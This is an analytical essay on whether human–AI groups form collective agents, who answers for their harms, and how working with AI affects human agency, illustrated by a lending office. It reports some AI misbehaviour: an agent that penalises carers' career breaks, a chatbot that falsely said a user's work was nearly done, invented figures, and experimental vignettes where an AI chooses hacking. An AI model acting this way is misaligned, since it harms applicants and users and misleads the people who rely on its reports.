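In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group is a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does, regardless of what goes on inside it. They tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and then predicted each country's new level of pollution as if the country were one agent with its own preferences.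 They compared these predictions with a baseline prediction that nothing would change.

The results depended heavily on how the countries voted. With median voting, in which the middle preference wins, treating the countries as agents cut the prediction error by 88.6%. With the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the losses their votes cause others, it cut the error by 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it made the predictions 9.3% worse than the baseline. This was a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, but it supports List and Pettit's emphasis on procedure, because it suggests that whether much the same people behave like a single agent can depend on how they combine their votes.

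Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a collective agent can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. Some AI systems learn through an actor and a critic. The actor picks whatever the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward, but together they behave like an agent with that goal. Ana and the agent could work in a similar way. If the agent learned only to write drafts that Ana rated highly, and Ana's ratings were only her best predictions of who would repay, the pair would pursue loan repayment even though neither had that goal.

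One of their proofs suggests a practical check. Under certain assumptions, members who never change how they decide, whatever happens around them, can't form an agent in any interesting sense. The lender could announce that it will accept less risk and see whether the office's decisions change to match. But this test has the same weakness as List and Pettit's. If the office always obeyed two copies of one model, its decisions would be very easy to predict, and the predictions wouldn't show that Ana made no difference.

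### The argument for hybrid collective agents

None of these accounts was designed for mixed groups. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) makes the case that people and AI systems, which it calls human–machine hybrids, can form a genuine collective agent. It argues that traditional theories make a mistake by looking at what each member is like inside. That approach excludes AI systems from the start if they aren't conscious. We should look instead at what the whole system can do, and the paper proposes three criteria:

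- Goal alignment: the parts share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together. The AI system doesn't have to appreciate the goals, any more than a calculator appreciates the beauty of a formula, but it must follow them reliably.
- Functional complementarity: the people and the AI system contribute different abilities, and together they achieve something that neither could achieve alone.
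- Stable interactivity: they go on adjusting to each other over time, and their cooperation survives errors and surprises.

Several AI systems that trade shares and swap information would not form a group agent, because they have no unified goal. A human body is a poor comparison for a hybrid agent made up of people and AI systems, because the body's cells aren't agents. The people in a hybrid agent remain agents and can still steer the goals of the whole.

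The paper also requires close integration. In "weak equivalence", the person and the AI system work side by side and someone combines their outputs. Only "strong equivalence" produces a collective agent, and it requires continuous feedback through which each side shapes the other's thinking.

The lending office does badly by this standard. The loan officer and the AI agent have aligned goals, at least on paper. They complement each other on a difficult file, when she phones an employer while the agent compares three years of bank statements, but on a routine file she adds little more than a signature. Stable interactivity would require her corrections to change how the agent handles later files, which they won't if it starts each file afresh. Joint action can occur on some files and not others, but a group agent has to last, and a few well-integrated files a day are probably not enough to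 sustain one.

The argument has its own problems. One of its main examples is a radiologist who learns to read an AI system's confidence levels while the system improves from the radiologist's feedback, but the paper earlier uses medical diagnosis to illustrate an AI system that lacks strong equivalence. By the paper's own account, nobody yet knows how to measure strong equivalence accurately, so its most important requirement is hard to apply. The definition of a hybrid agent also includes human control of the goals, so the lender would have to establish that control before calling the office a hybrid agent, and couldn't cite the label as evidence of it.

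### Cognitive bloat

If contributing to a group's thinking is enough for membership, the group may include almost everything it uses. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat". *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* illustrates it with a scholar who relies on Google and Wikipedia while writing a paper. It would be absurd to conclude that Google's servers had become part of her mind.

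The philosopher Robert Rupert made a related argument in 2004. Human memory has quirks that a notebook lacks. For example, old memories interfere with new ones, and people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were told. Rupert therefore concluded that it makes little scientific sense to put notebooks and memories in the same category.

The 2025 paper replies that an AI system is much more active than a notebook because it responds to feedback and in turn influences what people think. The paper then tightens the criterion so that a component belongs to the agent only if it is both inseparable from and indispensable to the way the whole system processes information.

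This stricter rule risks counting the lending office's customer database as a member while excluding Ben. The database is deeply embedded in the office's work, and the office couldn't function for a day without it, but nobody thinks it is a colleague. The office would carry on if Ben resigned tomorrow, but members of ordinary groups are usually replaceable too.

Pettit offers a more promising test of membership. People belong to a group agent if they go along with it intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that their actions will contribute to the group's. Even an employee who took the job to avoid starvation is a member. Bees in a hive fail this test because they do their parts more or less mechanically.

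Ben clearly passes this test and the database clearly fails it, but the AI agent is harder to classify. Unlike a bee, it can describe the office's purpose and explain how its assessment serves that purpose, but it is unclear whether this amounts to going along with the office intentionally. The lender can judge who has influence without answering that question, because two copies of a model leave Ana equally powerless whether they are members or equipment.

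### Practical reason

Another objection resembles Zhang and Varshney's case against acting jointly with AI systems. Critics influenced by the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer hold that these systems lack practical reason, the ability to act on values and lived experience. For example, an AI system can calculate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but on this view it can't understand how much the defendant's remorse matters. They conclude that a judge can only use the system, not form a "we" with it.

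The 2025 paper answers that the critics overestimate human beings. Judges can't directly observe a defendant's remorse either, and they rely on inference, rules of thumb and unconscious bias. More importantly, collective agency depends on the members responding to each other reliably in pursuit of a goal, which doesn't require shared experiences.

That seems right, since large companies act coherently although most of their employees have never met, let alone shared a perspective. But the objection is stronger as a point about what the group would lack. The paper relies on people to supply moral judgement and sensitivity to context, and treats this as one of the strengths of a hybrid. On a routine file, Ana may supply neither. The office would then lack practical reason in the way the critics describe, even though Ana has it herself.

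### Whether talk of group agents can be paraphrased away

A more radical objection is that there are no group agents, at least in examples like these. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, analyses sentences such as "We lifted the piano". When several people lift it together, there is one event, the piano going up, and each person contributed to it. The sentence doesn't refer to an additional agent called "we". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ludwig has extended the analysis to sentences whose subject is a singular group.

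Ludwig applies it to a version of the discursive dilemma with three judges. Under the court's procedure, it must find the defendant guilty if separate majorities agree that a contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the court followed due process. Each judge rejects a different one of these claims, so none of them thinks the defendant is guilty, yet the court convicts.

Ludwig replies that "finding someone guilty" can mean either making a personal judgement about the evidence or making an official finding, which no judge could do alone. The judges jointly intend to follow the procedure, so each intends that they convict if the votes lead to that result. No further agent is needed to explain the conviction. Likewise, Ben can believe that the payslip is forged and still intend that the office lend if he is outvoted on the documents.

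This is a strong reply to the voting example, which on its own doesn't prove that the office has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry but adds that it rests on debatable assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. The reply is also harder to apply to a mixed group, because Ludwig's explanation depends on the judges' joint intention to follow the procedure, and there is no evidence yet that an AI agent can share such an intention. The natural paraphrase would be that only Ana and Ben decide, by a procedure that takes the agent's output as one of its inputs. With two copies of the model, the paraphrase would be that Ana and her employer have adopted a procedure of doing whatever the model recommends, which is much more informative than "the office decided".

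Ludwig's view also leaves room for hybrid agents. He discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the citizens of China follow simple rules that together reproduce the workings of a human mind and control a body. Functionalists hold that anything organised in the right way has a mind, whatever it is made of. Ludwig says that if they are right, the whole system is an *individual* agent, even though its parts are people. The 2025 argument is a functionalist one, so Ludwig could accept its conclusion and object only to the word "collective". The disagreement is about functionalism, and analysing sentences can't settle it.

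### One person, a small team and a company

One person with one assistant will almost never form a group agent. When Ana and the assistant disagree, Ana decides, so the pair has no view apart from hers. If she left, no group would remain. The closest exception would be a long partnership with a written record of past decisions, in which the assistant objected whenever Ana contradicted the record. Even then, the pair would not be a group agent as long as she could discard the record whenever she liked, because the record would only be an aid to her own decisions.

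A small team can pass if it has the right procedures. Ana, Ben and the agent would plausibly form a group agent if they decided borderline files by voting on each premise, kept to their earlier rulings even when they disliked the result, and revised those rulings as repayment figures came in. The group's agency would be thin, and Ludwig could still explain most of what it did through its members. The actual office doesn't pass, because Ana and Ben sign separate piles. On the same morning, Ana might accept an applicant whom Ben would refuse, and the inconsistency would go unnoticed.

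A company that uses AI in many roles easily passes the test, because it was a group agent before it adopted AI. If *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) is right, AI systems can't form such a company by themselves. It argues that groups of AI agents divide up work and follow routines but aren't organisations in the human sense, because they rely on protocols, shared memory and checks, whereas people rely on motivation, identity and trust. Whether a mixed group is an agent is a separate question from who should answer for the harm it does, which Storrs-Fox discusses in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*.

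For oversight, the greater danger in a company is that the two-copies problem can arise without a vote. Suppose the lender uses one model to draft its lending policy, assess applicants and review complaints. Each department has a human head, who sees that the AI system's output is consistent with the other departments' work. If the model misjudged an applicant, the same model would review the complaint, under a policy it helped to write. The company would look consistent, and no single department would be able to tell that this was because they all used the same model.

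### A checklist for group agency

To find out whether there is a group agent:

- Look for a judgement that belongs to the group and still guides it after the people who made it have left.
- Give the same file to different members a week apart. If the verdicts differ and nobody notices, the group has no single view.
- Look for a case in which the group kept to its earlier judgements although most members disliked the result.
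- Change something that ought to matter, such as how much risk the lender will accept, and see whether the group's decisions change to match.
- Try to explain a few decisions without mentioning the group. If the members' own beliefs and goals explain everything, there is little reason to add another agent.

To find out who has influence in it:

- For each person, count the outcomes that would have been different if that person had decided the other way.
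- Count copies of one model as a single voter unless their records show that they often disagree.
- List every stage at which the same model contributes, including the stages that are supposed to check its work.

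## Who is answerable when a mixed group does harm

Suppose Carmen, a hospital technician, has paid a $15,000 deposit on a flat and applies for a loan to buy it. She can afford the repayments, but she once spent two years out of work looking after her father. The AI agent recommends refusal because of her "unstable employment history". Ana, who has 4.8 minutes for the file, sees nothing wrong with the draft and signs it. Carmen loses the flat and her deposit.

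Everyone involved has a fairly good excuse. Ana followed the procedure and had no time to look into the career break. The office manager, who set the workload, had figures showing that the agent made fewer mistakes than the officers used to. The developer never told the agent to penalise career breaks. The agent started doing so because people had told it to limit bad loans. If all these excuses hold, it seems that no individual can fairly be blamed for the serious harm Carmen suffered. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

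Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap for learning machines in 2004, arguing that their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do. The same problem arises in organisations that use no AI. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster.

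Putting Carmen's file to a vote would not reliably help. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that votes like the one on income and documents can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one member dictates the group's decisions. In an office with two copies of one model, the dictator is an AI system, so the vote helps Carmen only if an AI system can be responsible.

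### Blaming the group

Storrs-Fox starts from Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Each person's share of the blame might be quite small, so he looks to the group agent for the rest. But he doubts that this will always work once AI agents fill many of the group's roles:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has none.
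2. Many philosophers argue that AI systems, now and in the near future, have none either.
3. A group of people gets its moral grasp from its members, who can see that "we" acted wrongly and change what the group does.
4. A mixed group can still get it from its human members, but the group is culpable for a particular act only if it could bring that grasp to bear on the act.
5. It can do that only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

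A mixed group with people in the wrong places could therefore do something terrible without being culpable.

The lending office isn't a group agent as it stands, so the relevant group is the lender. Ana understands that it is unfair to penalise someone for nursing a parent, and she had the power not to sign, but the draft didn't explain the career break. The lender is culpable if it is enough that she could have stopped the refusal. If she also needed a realistic chance of noticing the problem, the lender may not be culpable, and it will have escaped blame by overworking her. Storrs-Fox could avoid that awkward result by counting the manager's decision about her workload as part of what brought about the refusal.

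Storrs-Fox has not yet spelled out which roles people must fill, a question his 2024 post left for later. He spoke in July 2025 on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy, according to the agenda for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, and he lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review. The full argument does not seem to be in print. A similar thesis, in a work in progress summarised on the same page as *AI Declaration*, is that morally capable members must be suitably spread across the group's roles and connected to what it does.

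In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio (2024) disputes the first step, arguing that people can fairly blame a government or company that isn't a moral agent, because it can still hold and express its own moral positions. If the lender's written policy had treated career breaks as a warning sign, that would have been such a position. But in Carmen's case no policy mentioned career breaks, so it is harder to say what position the lender expressed.

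### Blaming only the people in it

Storrs-Fox argues that in many mixed groups the human members don't form a group agent of their own, which rules out the simpler option of blaming that agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form one, because they aren't coordinated apart from the company and have no goals as left-handers. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the remaining humans still wouldn't form one.

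This is convincing for Ana and Ben, who sign separate piles. It is less convincing for the lender's board, whose members are all human and meet, vote and keep minutes without the agent. The board could well be a group agent, and it could be to blame for approving the system. But it did not refuse Carmen's loan, so blaming it for approving the system leaves open who is to blame for the refusal.

Storrs-Fox also suggests requiring AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, because the group could then answer for what they do. By his own argument, membership alone isn't enough to make the group answerable. A lender could list an AI agent on its organisation chart and still have nobody in a position to notice what is unfair about a loan refusal.

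### Whether the AI agent could answer for itself

List disputes that the second step will always hold. He proposes three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control which option it takes. Companies can meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees, and List sees no reason in principle why AI systems couldn't. He doesn't treat the convenience of holding AI systems responsible as a reason to do so, since a hurricane isn't responsible for its damage just because nobody else is.

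The lending agent could probably explain why it is unfair to penalise a carer. People disagree about whether that ability amounts to moral judgement, but the agent didn't apply this reasoning to Carmen's file. It may also fail the information condition, if the application form has no space for explaining a career break and the agent can't ask about one.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that no set of capacities would make a robot morally responsible, because the way it was engineered deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. People don't choose their upbringing either, so the argument works only if engineering differs from upbringing in a relevant way. It may, since a developer can aim for a particular trait far more precisely than a parent can.

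Holding the agent responsible would also do little for Carmen, because the agent has no money. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take it on in full, backed by assets or insurance if necessary. Otherwise, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for the harm even if nobody was at fault. Carmen could then recover her deposit without proving who made the mistake, though she still wouldn't know whether anyone had wronged her.

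### Looking further back

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) compare autonomous machines with organisations, since people make and maintain both. An organisation has operators, who contribute directly to what it does, and enablers, such as managers and regulators, who make that possible. A fully autonomous machine has only enablers. The lending agent is somewhere in between, because Ana operates it, at least formally.

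They argue that a responsibility gap is a contradiction. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So blame can't be both fitting and impossible to assign. This argument seems too quick, because it builds a reason to assign blame into the meaning of "fitting". Someone who believes in gaps can reply that it would be fitting for somebody to answer for Carmen's loss but that there is nobody to do so, which is regrettable but not contradictory.

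Their explanation of why people see gaps everywhere is more persuasive. Some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame. In other cases people stop looking too early. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time it crashes, but is to blame for getting into it. Ana's excuse likewise points back to whoever gave her a hundred files a day. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticise List for asking how much blame a human being would deserve for the same act. If a machine has no moral understanding, they say, a young child is a better comparison, and young children aren't blameworthy. (People do tend to look around for the parents, which rather supports the point about enablers.)

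They worry about a control gap, in which the control an agent actually exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The lending agent can cause Carmen to lose a flat, but it can't distinguish a carer from someone who keeps getting fired. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap before anyone gets hurt. They could make the agent a moral agent, give its operators meaningful control, add safety barriers or restrict where it works. A barrier might block any refusal based on a career break until an officer has spoken to the applicant.

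On this view the manager is probably to blame, because an average error rate can't show whether errors fall mainly on carers, and a sample of refusals might have shown it. But if no reasonable check would have revealed the problem, the refusal was an accident.

### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. He is concerned with answerability rather than blame, where answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account,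 and perhaps an apology.

Ana, the manager, the developer and the people who tested the agent would all be answerable to Carmen by this standard, and none of them would owe her less because the others owe her something too. But she can't realistically pursue them all, and picking one would be arbitrary. Kiener proposes that someone voluntarily take responsibility, which permits others to hold that person answerable without injustice.

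This is compatible with a gap in blame, since ten people could owe Carmen an explanation without any of them deserving blame. Kiener thinks that a working system of answerability would remove the need for blame unless the explanations revealed a fault. That seems optimistic, because sincere explanations would not by themselves make up Carmen's $15,000 shortfall.

A mathematical result gives another reason for doubting that responsibility can always be divided neatly. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four requirements for dividing it among individuals:

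- Nobody bears responsibility without contributing causally.
- Nobody bears more than they could foresee.
- At least one agent bears a non-trivial share of every type of outcome.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They prove that, within their model, no division meets all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and AI systems influence each other in a loop. They calculate an agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the loop, so for Ana and the agent it would be 0.5. More oversight or auditing doesn't help unless it lowers the agent's autonomy.

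Ana and the agent form a loop mainly on difficult files, where they revise the assessment together. So the theorem is most likely to apply where Ana is most involved, and least likely where she just signs. This is a reason to question the requirements rather than to discourage her involvement. Anyone who accepts that some harms are accidents will already doubt that the shares must always add up to the whole.

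### How people assign responsibility in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with just under 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system contribute to hacking bank accounts, then rated each from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and other measures. The second experiment, with 159 participants, varied who chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking).

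| Who chose what | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human chose goal, AI chose means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Letting the AI system choose the means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change the causal ratings. The third experiment reversed the roles, with the AI system giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. Participants rated the human as more causal and more blameworthy, whether or not the AI system had specified the hacking. The fourth experiment added a careless developer, whom participants saw as highly causal. This lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI system.

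Carmen's refusal resembles the case in the middle row, because people set the goal and the agent chose to penalise career breaks. But Ana's job includes checking the AI system's work, and nobody in these stories has that job.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to her situation. In four studies, 1,801 participants were given stories in which a two-member team processed bank loans and something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. The stories left it unclear which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy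 than people.

The two sets of results are probably compatible, although they look contradictory. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who did what, and compared the human with the AI system in the same story. Nyilasy and colleagues left it unclear who was at fault, and compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a simpler pattern, in which participants blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine.

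These findings help to predict whom customers, managers and perhaps jurors will blame. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense. But common sense can be wrong, so the findings can't show who is in fact responsible. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans. When the user had set only the goal, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. A lender could presumably shift blame just by describing its software differently.

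### What each view asks of the people in the group

- For Storrs-Fox, someone who can recognise an unfair refusal needs a real part in making it. Ana would have to learn why Carmen had been out of work, and have time to act on it.
- List asks for people who knowingly and willingly operate, authorise or design the system. If the agent isn't fit to bear responsibility, its legal representatives must accept it in full before the agent handles any files.
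- Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask most of the people who buy the agent, configure it and set the workload. They must look for control gaps in advance, and Ana can't do it for them by signing more carefully.
- Kiener expects everyone who contributed to be ready to explain their part, and somebody to come forward for the rest.

The lender could meet Kiener's demand by naming that person in advance. The manager would be a better choice than Ana, because the manager can change the workload and the agent's instructions. Naming Ana would be convenient, since her name is already on the letter, but if Nyilasy and colleagues are right, people will tend to hold her responsible anyway, and she may hold herself responsible too.

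## How to tell whether working with AI enlarges or shrinks a person's agency

Ana may have to answer for Carmen's refusal, so it matters how much of the decision was hers. Working with the AI agent might have enlarged her agency or shrunk it. Asking her would not settle which, because people sometimes feel in charge of things they barely control, and people who get a lot done with an AI system don't always feel they did it.

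### Running with a friend and working for a university

In *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, Baker and Ebling start from the difference between "we did it" and "the university did it". They argue that joint action tends to make people feel that their own agency has grown (augmentation), while acting as a member of a large group agent often makes them feel that it has shrunk (diminution).

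Their main example is Kira, a composite of several real people. She is assistant head of the diversity office at a state university, and she believes in its work. Someone paints racist graffiti on a campus monument while state legislators are trying to cut the office's funding. The university responds with a statement, a "Day of Diversity" and some minor cuts to appease the legislators. The statement includes some of Kira's wording but seems to her out of touch with the problem. She spends most of her time answering emails, sitting in meetings and pointing people to the university's website. When she signs a memorandum that introduces a new policy, she knows she helped cause the policy but doesn't feel that she adopted it.

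Baker and Ebling call this alienation, because Kira's daily work doesn't seem to follow from what she values. She still cares about the students, but she has trouble seeing how the emails help them.

On Friday Kira goes running with her friend Emillio. She is a little faster, so they settle on a pace in between, and each adjusts when the other tires. Afterwards they talk for half an hour, partly about how to get up steep hills. Kira has accepted a constraint here too, since she can't race ahead and still be running with him. But the constraint comes from something she values, and both end up keener on running.

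One of Baker and Ebling's two explanations for the contrast concerns the kind of agent a university is. A "Humean" agent (after David Hume) represents some state of affairs, but not why it would be good, and acts to bring it about. An "Aristotelian" agent is drawn to an activity by a rough sense that it is worthwhile, and comes to understand its value better by doing it. Friendship is like this, because nobody could specify in advance what would count as completing it.

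On this view, people are often Aristotelian agents, but large group agents can only be Humean. A group that forms its goals through votes and committees needs options its members can accept or reject, so although their discussion may be subtle, the procedure produces only a yes or a no. As far as anyone knows, a university also has no mind to deepen its understanding of its values, so it can't empathise with its students even when it issues a statement supporting them.

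The other explanation is weak emergence. A weakly emergent thing depends entirely on its parts but has only some of their powers, because its structure restricts what the parts can do. Baker and Ebling imagine two communications directors, one who cares deeply about recruiting engineering students and one who doesn't. Each follows procedure and releases a well-written announcement, so the university does the same thing either way. It needs only some of each director's abilities, and anyone else with those abilities could fill the role.

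Unlike the goals of most joint actions, the goals of a large group tend to be hard for its members to see or revise, and they tend to lack the detail that explains why they matter.

This is a good explanation of a familiar experience, but it doesn't show how common the experience is. Baker and Ebling deliberately focus on badly arranged group agents and healthy joint actions, and set aside cases such as a bully who makes all the decisions for a follower, so some of the contrast comes from their choice of cases. They also accept that belonging to something larger can feel good, and that a large organisation can avoid much of the alienation if it is built from smaller joint projects.

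### Three questions for Ana and Ben

Baker and Ebling write only about human groups, so applying their argument to AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the three features of a group's goals, since a goal can be hard to see or revise whether people or AI systems are pursuing it. Their account of joint action is harder to apply to AI. Kira and Emillio share an understanding of why running is worthwhile, but nobody has shown that an AI agent can share Ana's understanding of why fair lending matters. A good session with the agent might still feel like augmentation to her, but that feeling would need a different explanation.

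The three features suggest questions that the lending office can investigate:

1. Can Ana see the goal? She knows that the office wants to limit bad loans. She probably doesn't know that the agent has turned this into a preference against career breaks. She could write down what she thinks counts against an applicant, then compare her list with the agent's actual refusals.
2. Can she revise it? Only file by file, unless she can persuade the manager to change the agent's instructions. The office could count how many of the officers' objections last year led to a change in the agent's instructions, and how long each change took.
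3. How much of what she values is left in it? Ana wants to lend to people who can repay, without penalising them for having nursed a parent. "Limit bad loans" covers only the first part. She and Ben could list the facts that would change their minds about a refusal, and check whether the application form has room for them.

Carmen's file fails on all three. On a routine file like hers, Ana is also in much the same position as the communications directors. The office needs her signature, but an officer less concerned about carers would have signed just as well.

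### Achievement, decision and feeling

Baker and Ebling are mainly concerned with how agency feels. Someone assessing the lending office needs to measure three things, and to keep them apart:

- Achievement is what the person and the AI system get done together, compared with what each could do alone.
- Decision is what the person can choose, change or undo, on the basis of accurate beliefs and their own values.
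- Feeling is whether the person experiences the action and its result as their own.

They can come apart in almost any combination:

| Situation in the lending office | Achievement | Decision | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and the agent rework a difficult application | Possibly better than either could do alone | Ana can change the verdict and knows why she might | Probably strong |
| Ana signs a hundred drafts | Many more files a day | She can refuse any file but has little time to find a reason to | Probably weak |
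| The agent fixes the verdict and lets Ana choose the tone of the letter | No change | Only the tone | Perhaps stronger than it should be |
| The manager edits one line of the agent's instructions | Depends on the edit | Affects thousands of applicants | Perhaps hardly any |

The manager has more control over the office's lending than anyone else in the table, but may see the edit as routine admin. A staff survey would measure only the last column. The lender could measure achievement by giving the same old applications to the officers alone, the agent alone, and the two together. It could measure decision by counting the verdicts that officers changed and checking whether they could have changed the others.

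### Feeling: what people experience when a computer acts for them

Psychologists often measure the sense of agency indirectly, through intentional binding. Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that when people deliberately cause a clear effect, such as pressing a key to sound a tone, the act and the effect seem closer together in time than they were. If the movement is involuntary, they seem further apart. Researchers therefore ask people to estimate the gap and treat an underestimate as a sign that they felt in control, whatever they say about it.

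Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe a 2011 study by Obhi and Hall in which two people pressed a button to sound a tone, one leading and the other following. The person who acted first reported having caused the tone, but both showed binding, which Obhi and Hall took as evidence of a "we" identity. When Obhi and Hall replaced one person with a computer, they didn't find the same binding, though participants still judged that they had caused the tone if the researchers told them so.

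In a 2014 experiment on giving orders, Pfister and colleagues had a leader press a button to cue a follower to press another. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final outcome. In 2012, Coyle and colleagues found that people kept their sense of agency when a computer helped them a little but lost some of it when the computer helped a lot, even though the help got them closer to their goals.

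Didion and colleagues ran two online experiments in which a computer took the follower's role, and analysed data from 35 people in the first and 47 in the second. In the first, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. The second was a simple game. In some rounds, participants pressed the left or right arrow key, the voice repeated the direction, and a ghost-shaped character moved to win or lose ten points. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. Participants estimated the time between these events, which was always less than three-quarters of a second.

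In the game, after an adjustment for the length of the gap, people underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the time between the voice and the movement by about 31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt agency over the computer's reply but not over the outcome. Choosing the direction didn't change this pattern, but it greatly affected participants' answers when the researchers asked them directly whether they had caused the movement. Those who had chosen the direction mostly thought they had, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly didn't.

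The timing results need some caution. The adjustment makes the errors average roughly zero across each experiment, so if one gap comes out short, another has to come out long. The difference between the gaps is therefore more informative than either figure alone, although Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern without the adjustment. They also measured the gap between the computer's voice and the movement, not between the participant's own key press and the movement. As they more or less acknowledge, moving a ghost is also very different from making a decision such as refusing a mortgage.

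If the results carry over, Ana may not feel that she refused Carmen, even if she knows that she did. Signing a draft is closer to pressing the space bar than to choosing a direction, because she starts something without specifying the result. Didion and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and consider their responsibility, since people can't rely on instinct to prompt them.

Reflection can also be wrong. In a 2004 experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly if they heard each movement described in advance. An AI agent that announces every step before taking it could similarly make Ana feel some control over a process she isn't directing. Designers can also deliberately encourage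 a feeling of partnership. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an AI agent whose developers gave it a friendly persona so that employees would treat it as a teammate rather than a tool.

### Feeling: what daily users report

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the impressions of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded examples of their use in a video diary and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again.

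Most participants believed that AI had made them more capable, and Beacock and colleagues sort the reported gains into five kinds:

- Instrumental: getting tasks done, such as fixing a door.
- Cognitive: thinking clearly and organising ideas.
- Affective: understanding and managing emotions.
- Relational: dealing with other people.
- Structural: finding a way through complex systems and institutions.

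Structural gains were the least common. One example was a parent in Singapore who learned enough about autism to judge whether clinicians were worth listening to. But people who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself.

These gains often mattered more to participants than accuracy did. A business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She still intended to keep using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in many other ways, including to leave a religious cult. A medical student who took investment advice that included an invented figure was not put off either, explaining that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable".

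The people who reported the largest gains had unstable lives and relied on chatbots for emotional and personal matters as well as work. People with more settled lives tended to use chatbots for narrower purposes and report smaller gains, and a few reported none. One participant who doubted her abilities kept revising the same work emails with ChatGPT, then blamed herself for wasting time.

The study is small, its participants were unusually keen users, and it was funded by Google, which sells a chatbot. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains participants felt could be illusory or could reduce their ability later. Several participants worried about this too, including one who noticed himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

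The tolerance of errors matters most for the lending office. If Ana feels that the agent has made her better at her job, she may keep relying on it after mistakes that ought to make her check it more closely, so her enthusiasm would be a poor guide to how well the agent works.

### Achievement: what field experiments found

The evidence about achievement is much stronger, at least for people compared with the same people working alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the published version, 791 professionals spent a day on real product problems from their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

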